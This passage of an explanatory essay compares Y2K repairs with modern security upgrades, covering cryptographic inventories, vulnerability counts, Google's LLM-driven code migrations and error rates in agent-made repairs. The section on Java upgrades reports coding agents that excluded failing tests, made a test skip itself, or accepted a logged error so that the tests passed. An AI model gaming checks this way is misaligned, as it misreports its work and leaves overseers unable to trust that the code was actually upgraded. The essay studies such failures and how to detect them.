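Users of *Carillon*, a similar tool for C programs, labelled the functions that dealt with dates. The tool then worked out what kind of year each variable might contain and coloured the variables on the screen accordingly. Taint analysis, a common security technique, is similar but uses the label "untrusted" instead of "date".

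Taint analysis starts where outside data enters a program, such as a box on a web page where visitors type their names. It follows the data through copies, calls and records, and gives a warning if any of it can reach a dangerous operation without an adequate check. For example, if the program pastes the visitor's name into a database command, someone who types part of a command instead of a name may be able to read or delete other people's records. As with `K7`, the variable that reaches the database may have a name that gives no hint of where its contents came from.

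The rules for spreading the label are slightly different for untrusted data than for dates. Comparing a typed password with the stored one does not make the stored one untrusted, so the tool must drop the rule that caught `RUN-DAY`. A check can also make untrusted data safe, whereas a date remains a date wherever the program copies it. The tool therefore has to judge whether the check is good enough for the place where the data will be used. Removing the characters that are dangerous in a web page may leave those that are dangerous in a database command.

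A larger difference is in what counts as dangerous. Two-digit years caused trouble in a few operations, mainly comparing, subtracting and sorting. Attackers can abuse more kinds of operation, and researchers keep finding new ones. Some flaws involve no dangerous operation. If a website lets any customer open any other customer's invoice, the flaw is a missing permission check, which can't be found by tracing variables through the code. A language model may well find it, because it can compare the code with what a program of that kind normally does. But there is no equivalent of AnnoDomini's list of doubtful places to show when the model has found every missing check.

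### Cryptography as a nearly closed list

A post-quantum inventory is much closer to the Y2K job. The widely used algorithms that a quantum computer would break are few and well known, and a program that uses one usually has to name it somewhere. In *An Assessment Framework for Application-Level Cryptographic Agility*, Rameshan and Messmer (2026) examined six systems through which programs use cryptography, including Google's Tink and Amazon's key management service, and found that all six require the program to specify an algorithm when it creates a key. This makes the affected code easier to find, even though it makes the upgrade itself more work.

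Finding the code can still take years. Rameshan and Messmer say that the move from SHA-1 to SHA-256, two hash functions that programs use in almost the same way, took about ten years because of the engineering work, which included identifying every application that used the old function. The list is only nearly complete because some uses are hard to spot, such as when a program reads the algorithm's name from a settings file or leaves the choice to a library or device whose source code the program's owner has never seen.

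Current tools find many of the uses and produce plenty of false alarms. Shaw (2026), in *Quantum-Safe Code Auditing*, tested a scanner that looks for 15 kinds of pattern, such as algorithm names and the calls that invoke them. It then sends each match to Anthropic's Claude, which judges whether the use is genuine, part of a test or harmless. The scanner reported 5,775 matches in five open-source libraries, and Shaw labelled a sample of 602 by hand:

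| What the match turned out to be | Matches |
|---|---|
| Genuine use of vulnerable cryptography | 298 |
| Test or example code | 188 |
| Harmless in its context, such as documentation | 110 |
| A safe variant of the algorithm | 6 |

Just under half of the matches were genuine. Shaw leaves out the test code, which a better configuration would have excluded, and gets a precision of 298 ÷ 414, or 72 per cent. He also reports a recall of 100 per cent, meaning that the scanner missed nothing. But his sample contained only places that the scanner had matched, so a use outside the 15 patterns could not have been counted as a miss. The five libraries are also an unusual test, because cryptography is their main purpose and their code is full of the relevant names.

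An owner can estimate how much a search has missed by running a second, different search and comparing the results, much as the Air Force compared its list with the central database. Suppose one search finds 80 uses, another finds 90, and 72 appear in both. The second search found 72 of the first one's 80, or 90 per cent. If it also found about 90 per cent of all uses, the total is about 100. The two searches together found 80 + 90 − 72 = 98, so about two are still missing. The estimate will be too low if both searches miss the same kinds of use, as two that rely on names would.

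Language models are fairly good at recognising cryptography in code they are given. Saha Dip, Fakorede and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption*, showed eight models 196 code changes and asked which post-quantum algorithms each change affected. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.88. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses an algorithm or names one that isn't there. On another sample, any two of the three human annotators chose exactly the same set of algorithms about 80 per cent of the time. The models had to identify new algorithms in changes that the researchers had already selected. An agent might do better or worse at searching a whole repository for old ones.

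Saha Dip and colleagues also found that developers still use the name Kyber alongside ML-KEM, the standard NIST based on that algorithm. They recommend that inventories record both old and new names. About 90 per cent of the post-quantum work they classified was maintenance of existing support, which suggests that an inventory will need regular updates after the first migration.

In a November 2022 memorandum, OMB told US agencies to submit a yearly list of systems that a quantum computer could compromise. Agencies began submitting these cryptographic inventories in 2023. The lists had to cover each agency's most important systems and any others it considered especially vulnerable, but not national security systems, so an agency could comply fully without having a complete inventory. The lists go to the White House and the government's cybersecurity agency, so outsiders cannot easily judge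 their accuracy. An entry also doesn't show whether a system that supports a new algorithm actually uses it, so that has to be tested.

### Undiscovered flaws as an open list

The catalogue of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities is also a kind of inventory, and by mid-November 2026 it had gained more than twice as many entries that year as in all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries by the afternoon of 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Google's monthly figures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

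These figures measure how hard people have looked. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the new entries to searches with AI. Anthropic's search programme, Glasswing, accounted for 442 of them by 9 November, or about 0.5 per cent. The rest came from the many other researchers and companies now examining code, often with AI tools.

The FAA's inventory also grew by a fifth in six weeks, but the agency owned a limited number of systems, so each one it found left fewer to find. Nobody knows how many security flaws a large program contains. A new model may expose a whole class of flaws that earlier searches missed, and programmers add more whenever they write code, including code that repairs old ones.

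In early November Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux operating system, saw signs that the surge of AI-prompted patches had peaked, according to an article that Hendrix and Faler list. If he is right, the flaws may be running out, or today's tools may have found most of what they can. The number of new reports is not enough to tell which.

Defenders would benefit from even just a list of the flaws that attackers use. VulnCheck puts these at about 1.4 per cent of the total, which would be around 1,400 for the year so far. Google counted 141 in the first eight months. They presumably use different tests, so even this shorter list depends on who compiles it.

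Attackers can read the lists as well. Google's researchers think some may be using AI to compare software before and after a patch and learn how to exploit the flaw it fixed. If an organisation's inventory misses a machine, that machine becomes easier to attack once the patch is public, whereas repairing other systems for Y2K did not make a forgotten one more dangerous.

### Which upgrades can have a finished inventory

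The list is easiest to complete for a rewrite in a memory-safe language. The engineers replace every file written in C or C++, so they don't need to know which ones contain memory errors. The build instructions already list these files. Rust lets programmers bypass some of its checks, but only in blocks marked "unsafe", so an agent can find these exceptions by searching for that word. Listing everything outside the library that depends on it is harder, and more than half of the Defense Department's 223 entries lacked this kind of information.

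An organisation replacing its cryptography can list nearly every place that uses it if it has the source code and checks separately for uses that a search by name would miss. For purchased products, it has to rely on the vendor. A list with known gaps is more useful than one that only looks complete, so the organisation should also record the places it could not resolve, as AnnoDomini did.

An organisation that knows what software it owns can check it against the disclosed flaws, but the resulting patch list is complete only for the day it is made. At August's rate, about 350 new entries will appear in the catalogue the next day, though most will concern software that the organisation does not use. The list also cannot include flaws that nobody has found.

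An AI coding agent can sometimes work from a list of operations instead of a list of flaws. For example, engineers can list every place where the program builds a database command out of text, instead of looking for each place where a visitor could slip in a command, and replace them all with a form that keeps commands and data apart. Because a simple rule defines the list, an agent can work through all of it and a second search can check the result. However, the agent will change many lines that were never vulnerable, and it could introduce an error in any of them.

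## Choosing a repair that works across interdependent files

Once a Y2K team had found the dates in a program, the edits were easy to make but hard to coordinate, because programs shared data. A new date format in one program could break every other program that read the same file, including programs in another department or another government. Teams could choose a thorough repair that forced everyone to change together, or a quicker one that left most files unchanged.

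### Windowing, field expansion and bridges

Field expansion, the thorough repair, would widen `DUE-DATE` in the overdue-loan program from six digits to eight, so that 15 January 2000 becomes 20000115 instead of 000115. Each loan record is then two characters longer, so every program that reads the file needs the new layout, even if it never uses the date, and somebody has to convert the stored records. GAO warned that converting large databases took so long that agencies might want to do it off site.

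Windowing leaves the stored data unchanged and adds a rule to the programs that calculate with it. With a pivot of 50, a program treats the years 50 to 99 as 1950 to 1999, and 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049. The window covers exactly 100 years. A pension system that holds both a birth in 1930 and a payment due in 2045 can't use a single window, because those dates are 115 years apart.

*Prompt Actions Needed to Meet the Year 2000 Deadline*, an audit by the House of Representatives' inspector general, described another quick repair, called encapsulation. The system subtracts 28 years from each date before the old program uses it and adds them back afterwards. Weekdays and leap years repeat every 28 years, so a program using 1972 in place of 2000 still gets the right day of the week. The audit called field expansion "the preferred long-term solution" and encapsulation "an interim contingency measure".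 The House mostly avoided the choice, since 27 of its 33 Y2K projects replaced the old system and only five repaired it.

A bridge between the two formats drops the century when it converts four-digit years to two digits. It has to guess the century when converting the other way, so it needs its own pivot year. GAO also told agencies to install filters, which check incoming data and keep bad dates out of important systems.

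| Repair | Code to change | Stored data to convert | Coordination | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field expansion | Every program that reads or writes the record | All of it, including archives | Everyone who shares the data switches together or uses a bridge | Until the year 9999 |
| Windowing | Programs that compare, subtract or sort dates | None | Everyone who shares the data uses the same pivot | Until dates leave the 100-year window |
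| Encapsulation | Routines that take dates in and out | None | Little, if every route in and out makes the adjustment | Until the end of 2027, when the shifted year reaches 2000 |
| Bridge | Only the connection | None, because it converts data in transit | Both sides agree on formats and a pivot | Until either side changes its format |

### Two correct programs that disagree

Steve Angelo, an executive at a company that sold Y2K inspection tools, described a trap in windowing in ESJ's *Post-2000 Errors*. One application might use a pivot of 50 and another a pivot of 35. They then read the stored year "40" differently:

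- pivot 50: 40 is below the pivot, so the year is 2040
- pivot 35: 40 is above the pivot, so the year is 1940

Suppose a bank's mortgage program uses 50 as its pivot year and stores the end date of a loan due in 2040 as "40". The collections program uses 35 because its programmers were thinking of customers' birth years. When it reads the mortgage file in 2000, it interprets "40" as 1940 and treats the loan as 60 years overdue.

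Each program passes its own tests. The mortgage program saves 2040 and reads back 2040, and the collections program correctly handles a customer born in 1940. Even a joint test could miss the conflict, because the programs interpret only the two-digit years 35 to 49 differently. Test records dated 1999, 2000 and 2005 would pass between them correctly.

Angelo gave this as an illustration and did not name a company where it had happened. ESJ's *Countdown to Year 2000* lists it among the problems that an independent inspection of the code could catch. An organisation could also prevent it by having all its programs call one shared routine to work out the century, but that would not help with data from outside.

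### Data from other organisations

By the summer of 1998, auditors considered faulty data from other governments and companies a greater threat than faulty code in government systems, according to Route Fifty's *GAO* (1998).

Ten federal agencies told GAO about 702 data exchanges with foreign governments or companies. These made up less than 1 per cent of all exchanges agencies reported, which puts the total above 70,000. The agencies had agreed on a date format for only 98 of the 702. In early 1998 about half the federal agencies were still working out whether their exchanges could handle dates after 1999, and only two of 39 state-level organisations had finished doing so.

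Federal and state coordinators had settled on a four-digit year as the common format. OMB had told agencies to list their data exchanges by February 1998 and contact their exchange partners by March, but nobody had set dates for later steps such as testing.

GAO wanted agencies to warn their partners about the consequences of missing the federal schedule. OMB declined, saying the partners already knew. It also thought national test days would be impractical. In 1999, however, it told agencies to test the programmes that mattered most to the public end to end, following data through every system that handled it.

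These tests were often late or incomplete. The DoD Inspector General's *End-to-End Testing for Personnel Systems* (1999) found that the tests covered 36 of the 91 mission-critical personnel systems. The Navy did not begin testing until September 1999. For the system that managed civilian staff, the Air Force reused data from an earlier test of that system alone, which provided no new evidence that it would work with the systems connected to it. The Air Force disputed that its test was less rigorous than the rules required. At the House of Representatives, auditors found no firm plans for end-to-end tests in 1998, although the House's legislative system exchanged data with the Senate, the Library of Congress and the Government Printing Office.

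As far as anyone knows, this caused few serious failures, though the misdated Medicare claims were the kind of input GAO had worried about.

### The failures of January 2020

A programmer who needs more years after 2000 can raise the pivot, but each year added to the end of the window removes one from the beginning. Sophos' *Is the Y2K bug alive after all* explains how raising the pivot could postpone the fault by two decades. With a pivot of 20, a program reads 19 as 2019 and 20 as 1920, so it works until the end of 2019.

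Several systems failed at about that time. Thousands of cash registers from the Polish firm Novitus could not print receipts. The wrestling game WWE 2K20 stopped working at midnight, and its developers issued a fix within a day. The maker of Splunk, a program that looks for errors in computer systems, had found a 2020 fault in November and sent its customers a correction. *The Pull of the Present* (2020) and the New Scientist article quoted in Slashdot's *This Year's Y2K20 Bug Came Directly From 'A Lazy Fix'* (2020) both blame Y2K programmers who chose windowing because it was faster and cheaper.

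The evidence linking the 2020 failures to Y2K repairs is weaker than it first appears. WWE 2K20 came out in October 2019 and the company behind Splunk started in 2003, so neither product went through a Y2K repair, though their programmers may have copied an old rule. New York's parking meters, which stopped taking cards on 1 January 2020, probably had a different fault. Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?* (2020) traced it to an anti-fraud setting that the operator had not updated. City workers then had to correct the meters one at a time, 14,000 of them according to Government Technology (2020).

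Windowing has an expiry date, which the system's owner can calculate in advance. It is therefore a sound choice for a system due to retire in five years, as long as someone records the date in case the system stays in use longer than planned. The programmers who left out the "19" in the 1960s also expected their software to be replaced in time.

### How Google widened its identifiers

Google has carried out a modern equivalent of field expansion. Its advertising business, which runs on more than 500 million lines of code, gives each user, merchant and campaign a numeric ID. Many of these IDs were 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. As the numbers began to run out, Google had to widen the IDs to 64 bits everywhere its software stored or used them.

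Engineers had already widened one ID by hand. They searched the code for its name and changed what they found, which took about two years. In Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, an invented toy shop illustrates why this was hard. The shop's program checks the highest bit of a toy's ID to see whether the toy is new:

`firstBitIsOne(toy.getToyId(), 31)`

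Once the ID has 64 bits, the 31 must become 63. A search for `getToyId` finds the line but doesn't show that the 31 is wrong, and the software still builds without an error.

The new system starts from the definition of an ID and uses Google's index of its own code to find every reference to it, then the references to those references, up to five steps away. This search deliberately collects too much. Simple rules pick out the places that certainly need a change, such as a test that uses a small ID, and discard those that certainly don't. Developers investigate whatever the rules can't sort. The team had considered tracing the data itself, as some Y2K tools did, but thought it would take too much work to cover all the ways thousands of programmers had written their code.

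A version of Google's Gemini model then makes the edits. It receives a whole file, a list of suspect lines and a short instruction in English, and it may also change other lines. Under the same instruction, it must use IDs above ten billion in the tests. A 32-bit field can't hold a number that large, so these tests can expose a field that is still too narrow, much as setting the clock to 2000 could expose a two-digit year.

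The system makes three attempts at each file and puts the results through six checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. The model has returned a complete answer.
2. The edit changes more than the spacing.
3. The file is still valid code and differs in substance from the original.
4. The model does not answer "no" when the system asks whether the change was necessary.
5. The software builds.
6. The existing tests pass.

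If no attempt succeeds, a developer edits the file by hand. Developers also review every successful edit before sending it to the team that owns the code, which decides whether to accept it.

Over 12 months, three developers used the system to widen 39 IDs and submitted 595 code changes. The model wrote 36 per cent of the changes alone and drafted another 38 per cent that people then corrected. People wrote the remaining 26 per cent. The model accounted for 69 per cent of the characters edited.

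The developers estimated that the system had halved the time a migration took, but nobody had tracked their hours, and they had helped to shape the system. Comparing 39 IDs migrated in one year with two years for a single ID also makes the result look more impressive than it is, because the IDs varied enormously in how much editing they needed. The smallest needed 23 characters of edits in one file, while the two largest accounted for nearly half of all the edits.

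People still had plenty to do. The model was weak in Dart, one of the programming languages involved, and some files were too long for it. When a team's tests were already failing for another reason, the developers had to ask that team to fix them first. The changes went to 306 reviewers in 149 teams. For the two largest IDs, the teams released the changes slowly and watched for problems, without help from the system.

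*How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) puts the model's share of the ID work higher, at 80 per cent of the modifications. It also reports that in most cases someone had to undo at least some of the model's edits because they were wrong or unnecessary. Google's *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (May 2026) repeats the 80 per cent figure and the estimate of halved time.

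Google finished a simpler job faster, using the same tools to move 5,359 test files from an old version of the JUnit testing library to a newer one in three months. About 87 per cent of the model's code was committed unchanged. Engineers could not review the edits as fast as the model produced them, so the team limited how many the model generated each week.

Google wanted to replace Joda, an old library for dates and times used in parts of its code, with Java's standard one. Thousands of places used Joda, and reviewers were available for only some of them at any time. The team grouped files that depended on one another, converted each group together and inserted conversion functions where new code met old. For small groups of files, senior engineers estimated that this saved 89 per cent of the time. However, some groups were huge, and the code index sometimes missed connections that the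 software made only while running.

All of this took place inside Google, which keeps its code in one repository, so its engineers can list nearly every program that reads an ID. In 1998 a federal agency could not list the programs that used its data at foreign ministries and banks, and no coding agent could have read their code. Google's experience supports using AI to expand fields within an organisation, but has little bearing on data exchanges between organisations.

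### Keeping many agents consistent

A large repository does not fit into a single request to a language model, so a system has to divide it up, and the parts may come back with incompatible assumptions. In *CodeMeepo*, Habibi, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked a model to translate a Java library into Python one module at a time, with no shared information. The result failed 271 tests, 243 of them because of a single naming mismatch between modules. As with the two pivots, either naming scheme would have worked if every module had used it.

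CodeMeepo, developed at Microsoft and published in October 2026, divides the work among eight agents. One studies the original program and designs the new one. Another splits the job into milestones, each with its own tests, and a third outlines the new program, setting its names and connections before the code is filled in. A translator then completes one milestone at a time. A separate validator runs the tests for that milestone and all earlier ones, so it quickly catches new code that breaks earlier code.

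The agents aren't allowed to write or change the tests that decide whether the translation is acceptable. An ordinary program with fixed rules determines the next step, so an agent can't end the job by declaring it finished. If a milestone keeps failing, the program records the failing tests, sets them aside and retries them once later.

After the last milestone, another agent compares the old and new programs piece by piece. Anything missing from the new program becomes a new milestone. The comparison matters because a program can pass every test and still lack a function that no test uses.

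The hardest program in the study has about 15,500 lines and manages the optical modules in network switches. It runs several tasks at once and shares databases with other software. CodeMeepo's translation from Python to Rust passed all 105 tests. ReCodeAgent, an earlier multi-agent system, passed 53 with the same underlying model, and a single agent passed 27. The comparison step also recovered four behaviours that none of the tests covered. Across all nine programs, CodeMeepo passed 1,334 of 1,348 tests and ReCodeAgent passed 1,129.

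The result is strong evidence that how agents divide and check their work matters, since the model was the same throughout. It is weaker evidence for rewriting C in Rust to remove memory errors. CodeMeepo passed all 63 tests on its four C programs, but the largest had only 1,399 lines. The researchers also wrote the 105 tests for the network program and built their own version of ReCodeAgent.

Larger translations remain less complete. In *Entropy-based Code Adversarial Translation for Real-world Repository Migration*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) moved three Android apps of 50,000 to 300,000 lines to Huawei's HarmonyOS. One agent edited the code, and another looked for defects without access to the first one's reasoning. The system kept an edit only if its estimate of the remaining defects fell. It beat the other systems in the study, with 74.7 per cent for overall quality, a score based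 partly on another AI agent's judgement.

Some dependencies lie outside the repository. *Environment-in-the-Loop* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function in NumPy, a numerical library, that keeps its name and usage from version 1 to version 2 but works under different constraints. Code that calls it looks correct and fails only when it runs. The paper proposes a separate agent to build and run the software during a migration, but does not test the idea.

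### Upgrades that pass by testing less

An agent that can't make two parts work together may find it easier to remove one of them. *FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in upgrades from Java 8 to Java 17. Such upgrades often matter for security. For example, version 3 of Spring Boot, a popular framework, needs Java 17, so an application on Java 8 can't get that version's security fixes until the whole application moves to Java 17.

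The researchers chose 228 open-source projects that worked on Java 8 but failed on Java 17. An upgrade had to build, pass the original tests, and keep test coverage (the share of the program's lines that run during the tests) within five percentage points of the original. Coverage usually drops if an agent deletes a failing test or the code it exercises.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced upgrades that built in 79.8 per cent of the projects and passed the tests in 63.2 per cent. Only 52.3 per cent also kept their test coverage, so about one in six of the upgrades that passed the tests failed the coverage check. Success rates were lower for projects with more code and more outside libraries. OpenRewrite, a conventional tool that applies fixed rules, achieved 7 per cent, though its makers never meant it to finish an upgrade unaided.

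In one project the agent excluded two failing tests from the build. In another, GPT-4.1 changed a test so that it skipped itself on newer versions of Java. In a third, subtler case, the upgraded program could not load a component that tracked order shipments, but it caught the error and logged it, so the test passed and the agent accepted the result.

The five-point limit came from an audit of 50 upgrades, in which legitimate changes always lowered coverage by less than 2.5 points and drops of more than five points always came from cheating. But many cheats also lowered coverage by less than five points, so the true success rate may be lower than 52.3 per cent. The models date from 2025 and today's are much better at this kind of work, so the figures are a poor guide to how often upgrades fail now. The check is still useful because it takes little effort and doesn't rely on the agent's account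 of what it did.

### Temporary repairs in security

Security engineers often need a temporary repair similar to windowing or a bridge, because they can't upgrade every program and every partner's systems on the same day. Whether such a repair is sound depends mainly on whether it provides the protection now or only keeps systems running until someone else provides it.

Organisations can already use hybrid encryption, in which two computers agree on one secret with an old method and another with a post-quantum method, then combine both to make the key for their traffic. An attacker needs both secrets to work out the key, so the connection stays safe if a quantum computer breaks the old method, or if someone finds a flaw in the new one, which has had less time in use. An organisation could reasonably keep this arrangement for years.

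Requiring both methods is much safer than accepting either. Suppose a server uses the hybrid method with upgraded customers and the old method alone with everyone else. The second group has no protection against a quantum computer, even though the server supports post-quantum encryption. An attacker can record their traffic today and decrypt it once such a machine exists, and a later upgrade won't protect what was already recorded. Similarly, if a program accepts an update with either a valid old signature or a valid new one, an attacker only needs to forge the old one.

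Upgrading stored passwords involves a similar choice. A website usually stores a hash of each password, and if the hash function is old and fast, a thief who steals the database can test billions of guesses. The site can't calculate new hashes from the passwords because it doesn't have them. It could replace each hash the next time the customer logs in, but customers who never return would keep the weak ones. Alternatively, it could wrap all the old hashes straight away by running them through a slow, modern function, and it can still replace these double hashes as people log in.

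A wrapper around old code is sound if it limits what an attacker can do after breaking in. For example, an engineer can run an image decoder written in C in a separate process that has no access to files or the network. The decoder may still contain memory errors, but an attacker who exploits one gains little. A wrapper that only rejects a known malicious image doesn't stop a slightly different image from exploiting the same error. It may be worth having for a week while someone prepares the real repair. A wrapper protects only the programs that go through it, so the owner needs to find any that call the old code directly.

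Compatibility layers let new code work with old code during a long migration. Google's conversion functions for dates were safe because a time means the same thing in either library. Converting between security schemes, however, often loses the protection of the stronger one. If a layer checks a strongly signed login token and then issues a weakly signed one for an older program, an attacker can forge the weak one.

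Windowing was attractive largely because it saved programmers' time, but coding agents now do much of the editing. Within one repository, an owner therefore has less reason to settle for a temporary wrapper when an agent could make a permanent repair by changing all the callers, provided enough people can review the result. The old reasons for a bridge still apply between organisations.

The owner of a windowed program knew when it would stop working. A security wrapper may stop protecting a system whenever someone finds a way around it, and the system will probably keep running, so the owner has to decide in advance when to remove the wrapper. Google's method for removing old feature flags, which programmers use to switch experimental features on and off, is a useful model. Nikolov and colleagues describe how Google's tools list flags that have not changed for a long time and Gemini removes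 them, along with the code that is no longer needed. An organisation could similarly list the places where its software still accepts old encryption, count the connections that use each one and have an agent delete any whose count has stayed at zero.

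## Errors introduced by the repairs

A programmer who repairs old code can introduce a new defect or fail to remove the old one. Either kind of repair is called a bad fix. *Software Defect Removal Efficiency* (Capers Jones & Associates, 2011) reports that in the 1970s IBM was already counting the defects that its repairs had added.

A bad fix to the overdue-loan program could have taken three forms. A programmer who searched only for "DATE" would have left the comparison of `K7` with `RUN-DAY` unrepaired (a missed location). One who found that line but wrote the century rule backwards, so that 00 became 1900 and 99 became 2099, would have made a wrong change. One who correctly widened `DUE-DATE` could still have caused a side effect by breaking another program that expected the old record layout.

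It helps to distinguish missed locations, wrong changes and side effects because different checks find them. A second search can find a missed location and a test of the edited line can expose a wrong change, but a side effect may appear in a program that nobody edited. AgileConnection's *The Y2K Bust*, written by a testing consultant, rates most date repairs at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of difficulty and calls their side effects the bigger problem. The spy-satellite ground station failed this way because two separately tested repairs were incompatible. A list of computing mishaps hosted by SRI, a research institute, includes a Y2K repair at the US tax agency that led to mistaken threats against 1,000 taxpayers.

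### Where the 1999 estimates came from

Several people put numbers on bad fixes before the rollover. Most of them had something to sell.

| Estimate | Basis | What the source sold |
|---|---|---|
| Capers Jones, Software Productivity Research: at least one defect per 144 lines of repaired COBOL | His firm's calculation | A Y2K verification service |
| Steve Angelo, Reasoning Inc.: three errors per 100 changes, even from the best programmer | "Statistics" that he did not identify | Code inspection |
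| Dan Galorath, Galorath Inc.: over 8,000 new defects in one client's 44 million lines | A model | Software estimates |
| Gartner: 10 to 100 errors left per 100,000 lines | A prediction | Advice |
| Pratt & Whitney: 3 per cent of repaired programs needed another change | A measurement | Jet engines |

Jones's and Angelo's figures come from the ESJ article on independent inspection. ESJ's *Stalking the Y2K Phantom Menace* (1999) mentions that Jones's firm offered the verification service and quotes him on a "second wave" of repairs caused by missed dates and bad fixes. Angelo was Reasoning's vice-president of marketing.

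Galorath's engineers used SEER-SEM, an estimating program, to plan the repair of a client's 682 systems. The model predicted that 8,000 defects would remain after all the repairs and tests, and that about 35 per cent of them would come to light in the first year. Galorath also told ESJ that the 500 largest US companies would face over four million new defects. Four million is 500 times 8,000, so the national figure appears to be this one client's forecast applied to all 500 companies.

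The estimates differ. Galorath's figure works out at one defect per 5,500 lines and Gartner's at one per 1,000 to 10,000. At Jones's rate, Galorath's client would have had about 305,000 defects, 38 times as many as the model predicted. Jones may have been counting defects before the final tests. To bring his count down to the model's figure, those tests would have had to remove 97 per cent of the defects, but his firm later put the US average for all methods of removing defects at about 85 per cent.

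Jones also estimated that seven new defects remained for every 100 Y2K fixes. According to AgileConnection, he based this on audits of Y2K projects. But *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes him giving the same 7 per cent for software repairs in general, and over 20 per cent for very complex and badly structured programs, so the Y2K figure may not be a separate finding. *Ten Myths About Y2K Inspections*, in Communications of the ACM, cites much higher, unattributed estimates that 70 per cent of first fixes are incorrect.

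CFO's *Testing the Code* (1999) reports that the jet-engine maker Pratt & Whitney ran a checking tool on a pilot group of 400 programs. Three per cent of the programs that had been through Y2K repair needed another change. All the errors were minor, and the tool found none in the other programs, where the company had found no dates to repair. The figure is a share of programs, not of changes, and a program could contain many changes. The tool looked only for date errors, so it would have missed other kinds of side effects.

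Angelo's figure of three errors per 100 changes is lower than Jones's 7 per cent, and nobody showed that it was right for Y2K. It is therefore best treated as a round number for working out consequences.

### What a small error rate does to a large upgrade

At three errors per 100 changes, an organisation that makes 10,000 changes should expect about 300 errors. A check that catches 90 per cent of them leaves 30. The average check catches 85 per cent and would leave 45. Capers Jones & Associates say the best projects can exceed 99 per cent, and a check that catches 99 per cent would leave three. Correcting the errors will also introduce new ones. At the same error rate, 270 corrections would add about eight.

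Thirty errors in 10,000 changes may be tolerable if each one does limited harm. But some security properties hold only if every change is right. Suppose an upgrade has to correct 100 places, each with a 97 per cent chance of success, and a mistake in one place makes a mistake in another no more likely. The chance that all of them are right is

0.97 × 0.97 × … (100 times) = 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5 per cent. A check that catches 90 per cent of the errors reduces the rate to 0.3 per cent per place, and the chance of complete success rises to 0.997¹⁰⁰, about 74 per cent. With 1,000 places it drops back to 5 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of getting all 100 places right, the owner needs an error rate of about one in 2,000 after checking.

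### When one agent repeats a mistake

The calculation assumed independent errors, as when many programmers each make their own mistakes. A coding agent may instead settle on one method and apply it everywhere. In the extreme case, it has a 3 per cent chance of choosing the wrong method, and it applies whichever method it chooses perfectly in all 100 places.

| | Independent slips | One shared decision |
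|---|---|---|
| Average number of places wrong | 3 | 3 |
| Chance that all 100 are right | 5% | 97% |
| Chance that all 100 are wrong | Practically zero | 3% |
| Chance that a random sample of 10 includes a mistake | 27%, if three places are wrong | 100%, if the method is wrong |

Repeating the same repair everywhere is an advantage when a security property depends on every repair being correct. It also makes a mistake easier to find, provided the reviewer can recognise it. A reviewer who shares the agent's misunderstanding will approve the mistake in all 100 places. A review that catches 90 per cent of independent mistakes may therefore catch either all of the repeated ones or none.

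*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that all five leading agents tested copied flaws from existing code into new code. They did so more when told to follow the project's conventions. Warnings against copying bugs reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The same agents often recognised the flaws when they reviewed the code afterwards, so a separate review step can catch some of them even when it uses the same model.

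Using a different model helps less than it would if models failed independently. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities independently write the same missile-launch program, and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used 23 models to write the program in three languages and kept the 48 versions that passed 200 preliminary tests. They then ran each version on the same million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these shared failures came from parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard.

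Ron and colleagues also had the programs vote in groups of three. The average number of failures dropped from 387 per program to 131 per group, and 68 per cent of the possible groups never failed. A second opinion from another agent is useful, but multiplying the two error rates would wrongly assume that the agents' errors are independent.

Security repairs show the same clustering. *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of six agent programs and six models on 150 Python tasks. It confirmed 95 "silent failures", patches that passed the available functional checks but still contained a vulnerability. All 95 came from 19 of the tasks, and one task accounted for 16, so something about those tasks evidently misled many different agents.

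Most of the failures began before the agent edited anything, usually because it had overlooked a security requirement or chosen an inadequate defence. One agent planned to use ECB, an encryption mode that reveals repeated patterns in the data, and wrote the vulnerable code two steps later. An agent could repeat such a decision in every file, so an engineer can save a lot of trouble by reviewing the plan and the first few edits before the agent does the rest.

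### Why one missed place can be enough

A date that programmers missed usually damaged one function. If three of a company's 100 date calculations were wrong in January 2000, the other 97 still worked, and staff could correct the three as they found them.

Suppose a website builds database commands from visitors' text in 100 places, and an agent makes 97 of them safe. An attacker who finds any of the other three may be able to read the same customer records as before. The repairs make the search longer, but the attacker can use AI to search too, so the repairs protect the database only once all 100 places are safe.

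This argument depends on how far an attacker can get from one flaw. An encrypted connection that the upgrade misses exposes only the data it carries, unless that data includes keys or passwords for other connections. If a program is only partly rewritten in Rust, a remaining C library can endanger the whole program unless the library runs in isolation. Some Y2K errors also had wide effects, such as an error in a century routine that every program shared, but no attacker was searching for the dates left unrepaired.

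The mruby case described by Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, shows how a repair can miss related places. Mruby runs programs written in the language Ruby, in two stages:

1. A compiler translates the program into simple instructions. When a function has 15 or more inputs, the compiler should pack them into a list.
2. An interpreter runs the instructions. If it sees 15 inputs, it expects to find a list.

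The compiler had an inconsistent rule, so in certain cases it passed 15 inputs without packing them. The interpreter then treated an ordinary value as the address of a list, read memory outside its assigned area and crashed.

The developers corrected the compiler's rule. An AI agent instead added a check at the point of the crash to confirm that the value was a list. That stopped the reported crash, but the same fault could still crash other routines in the interpreter that read inputs. The patch also failed if the first input was itself a list, because the check would pass and the program would silently use that list as if it held all the inputs.

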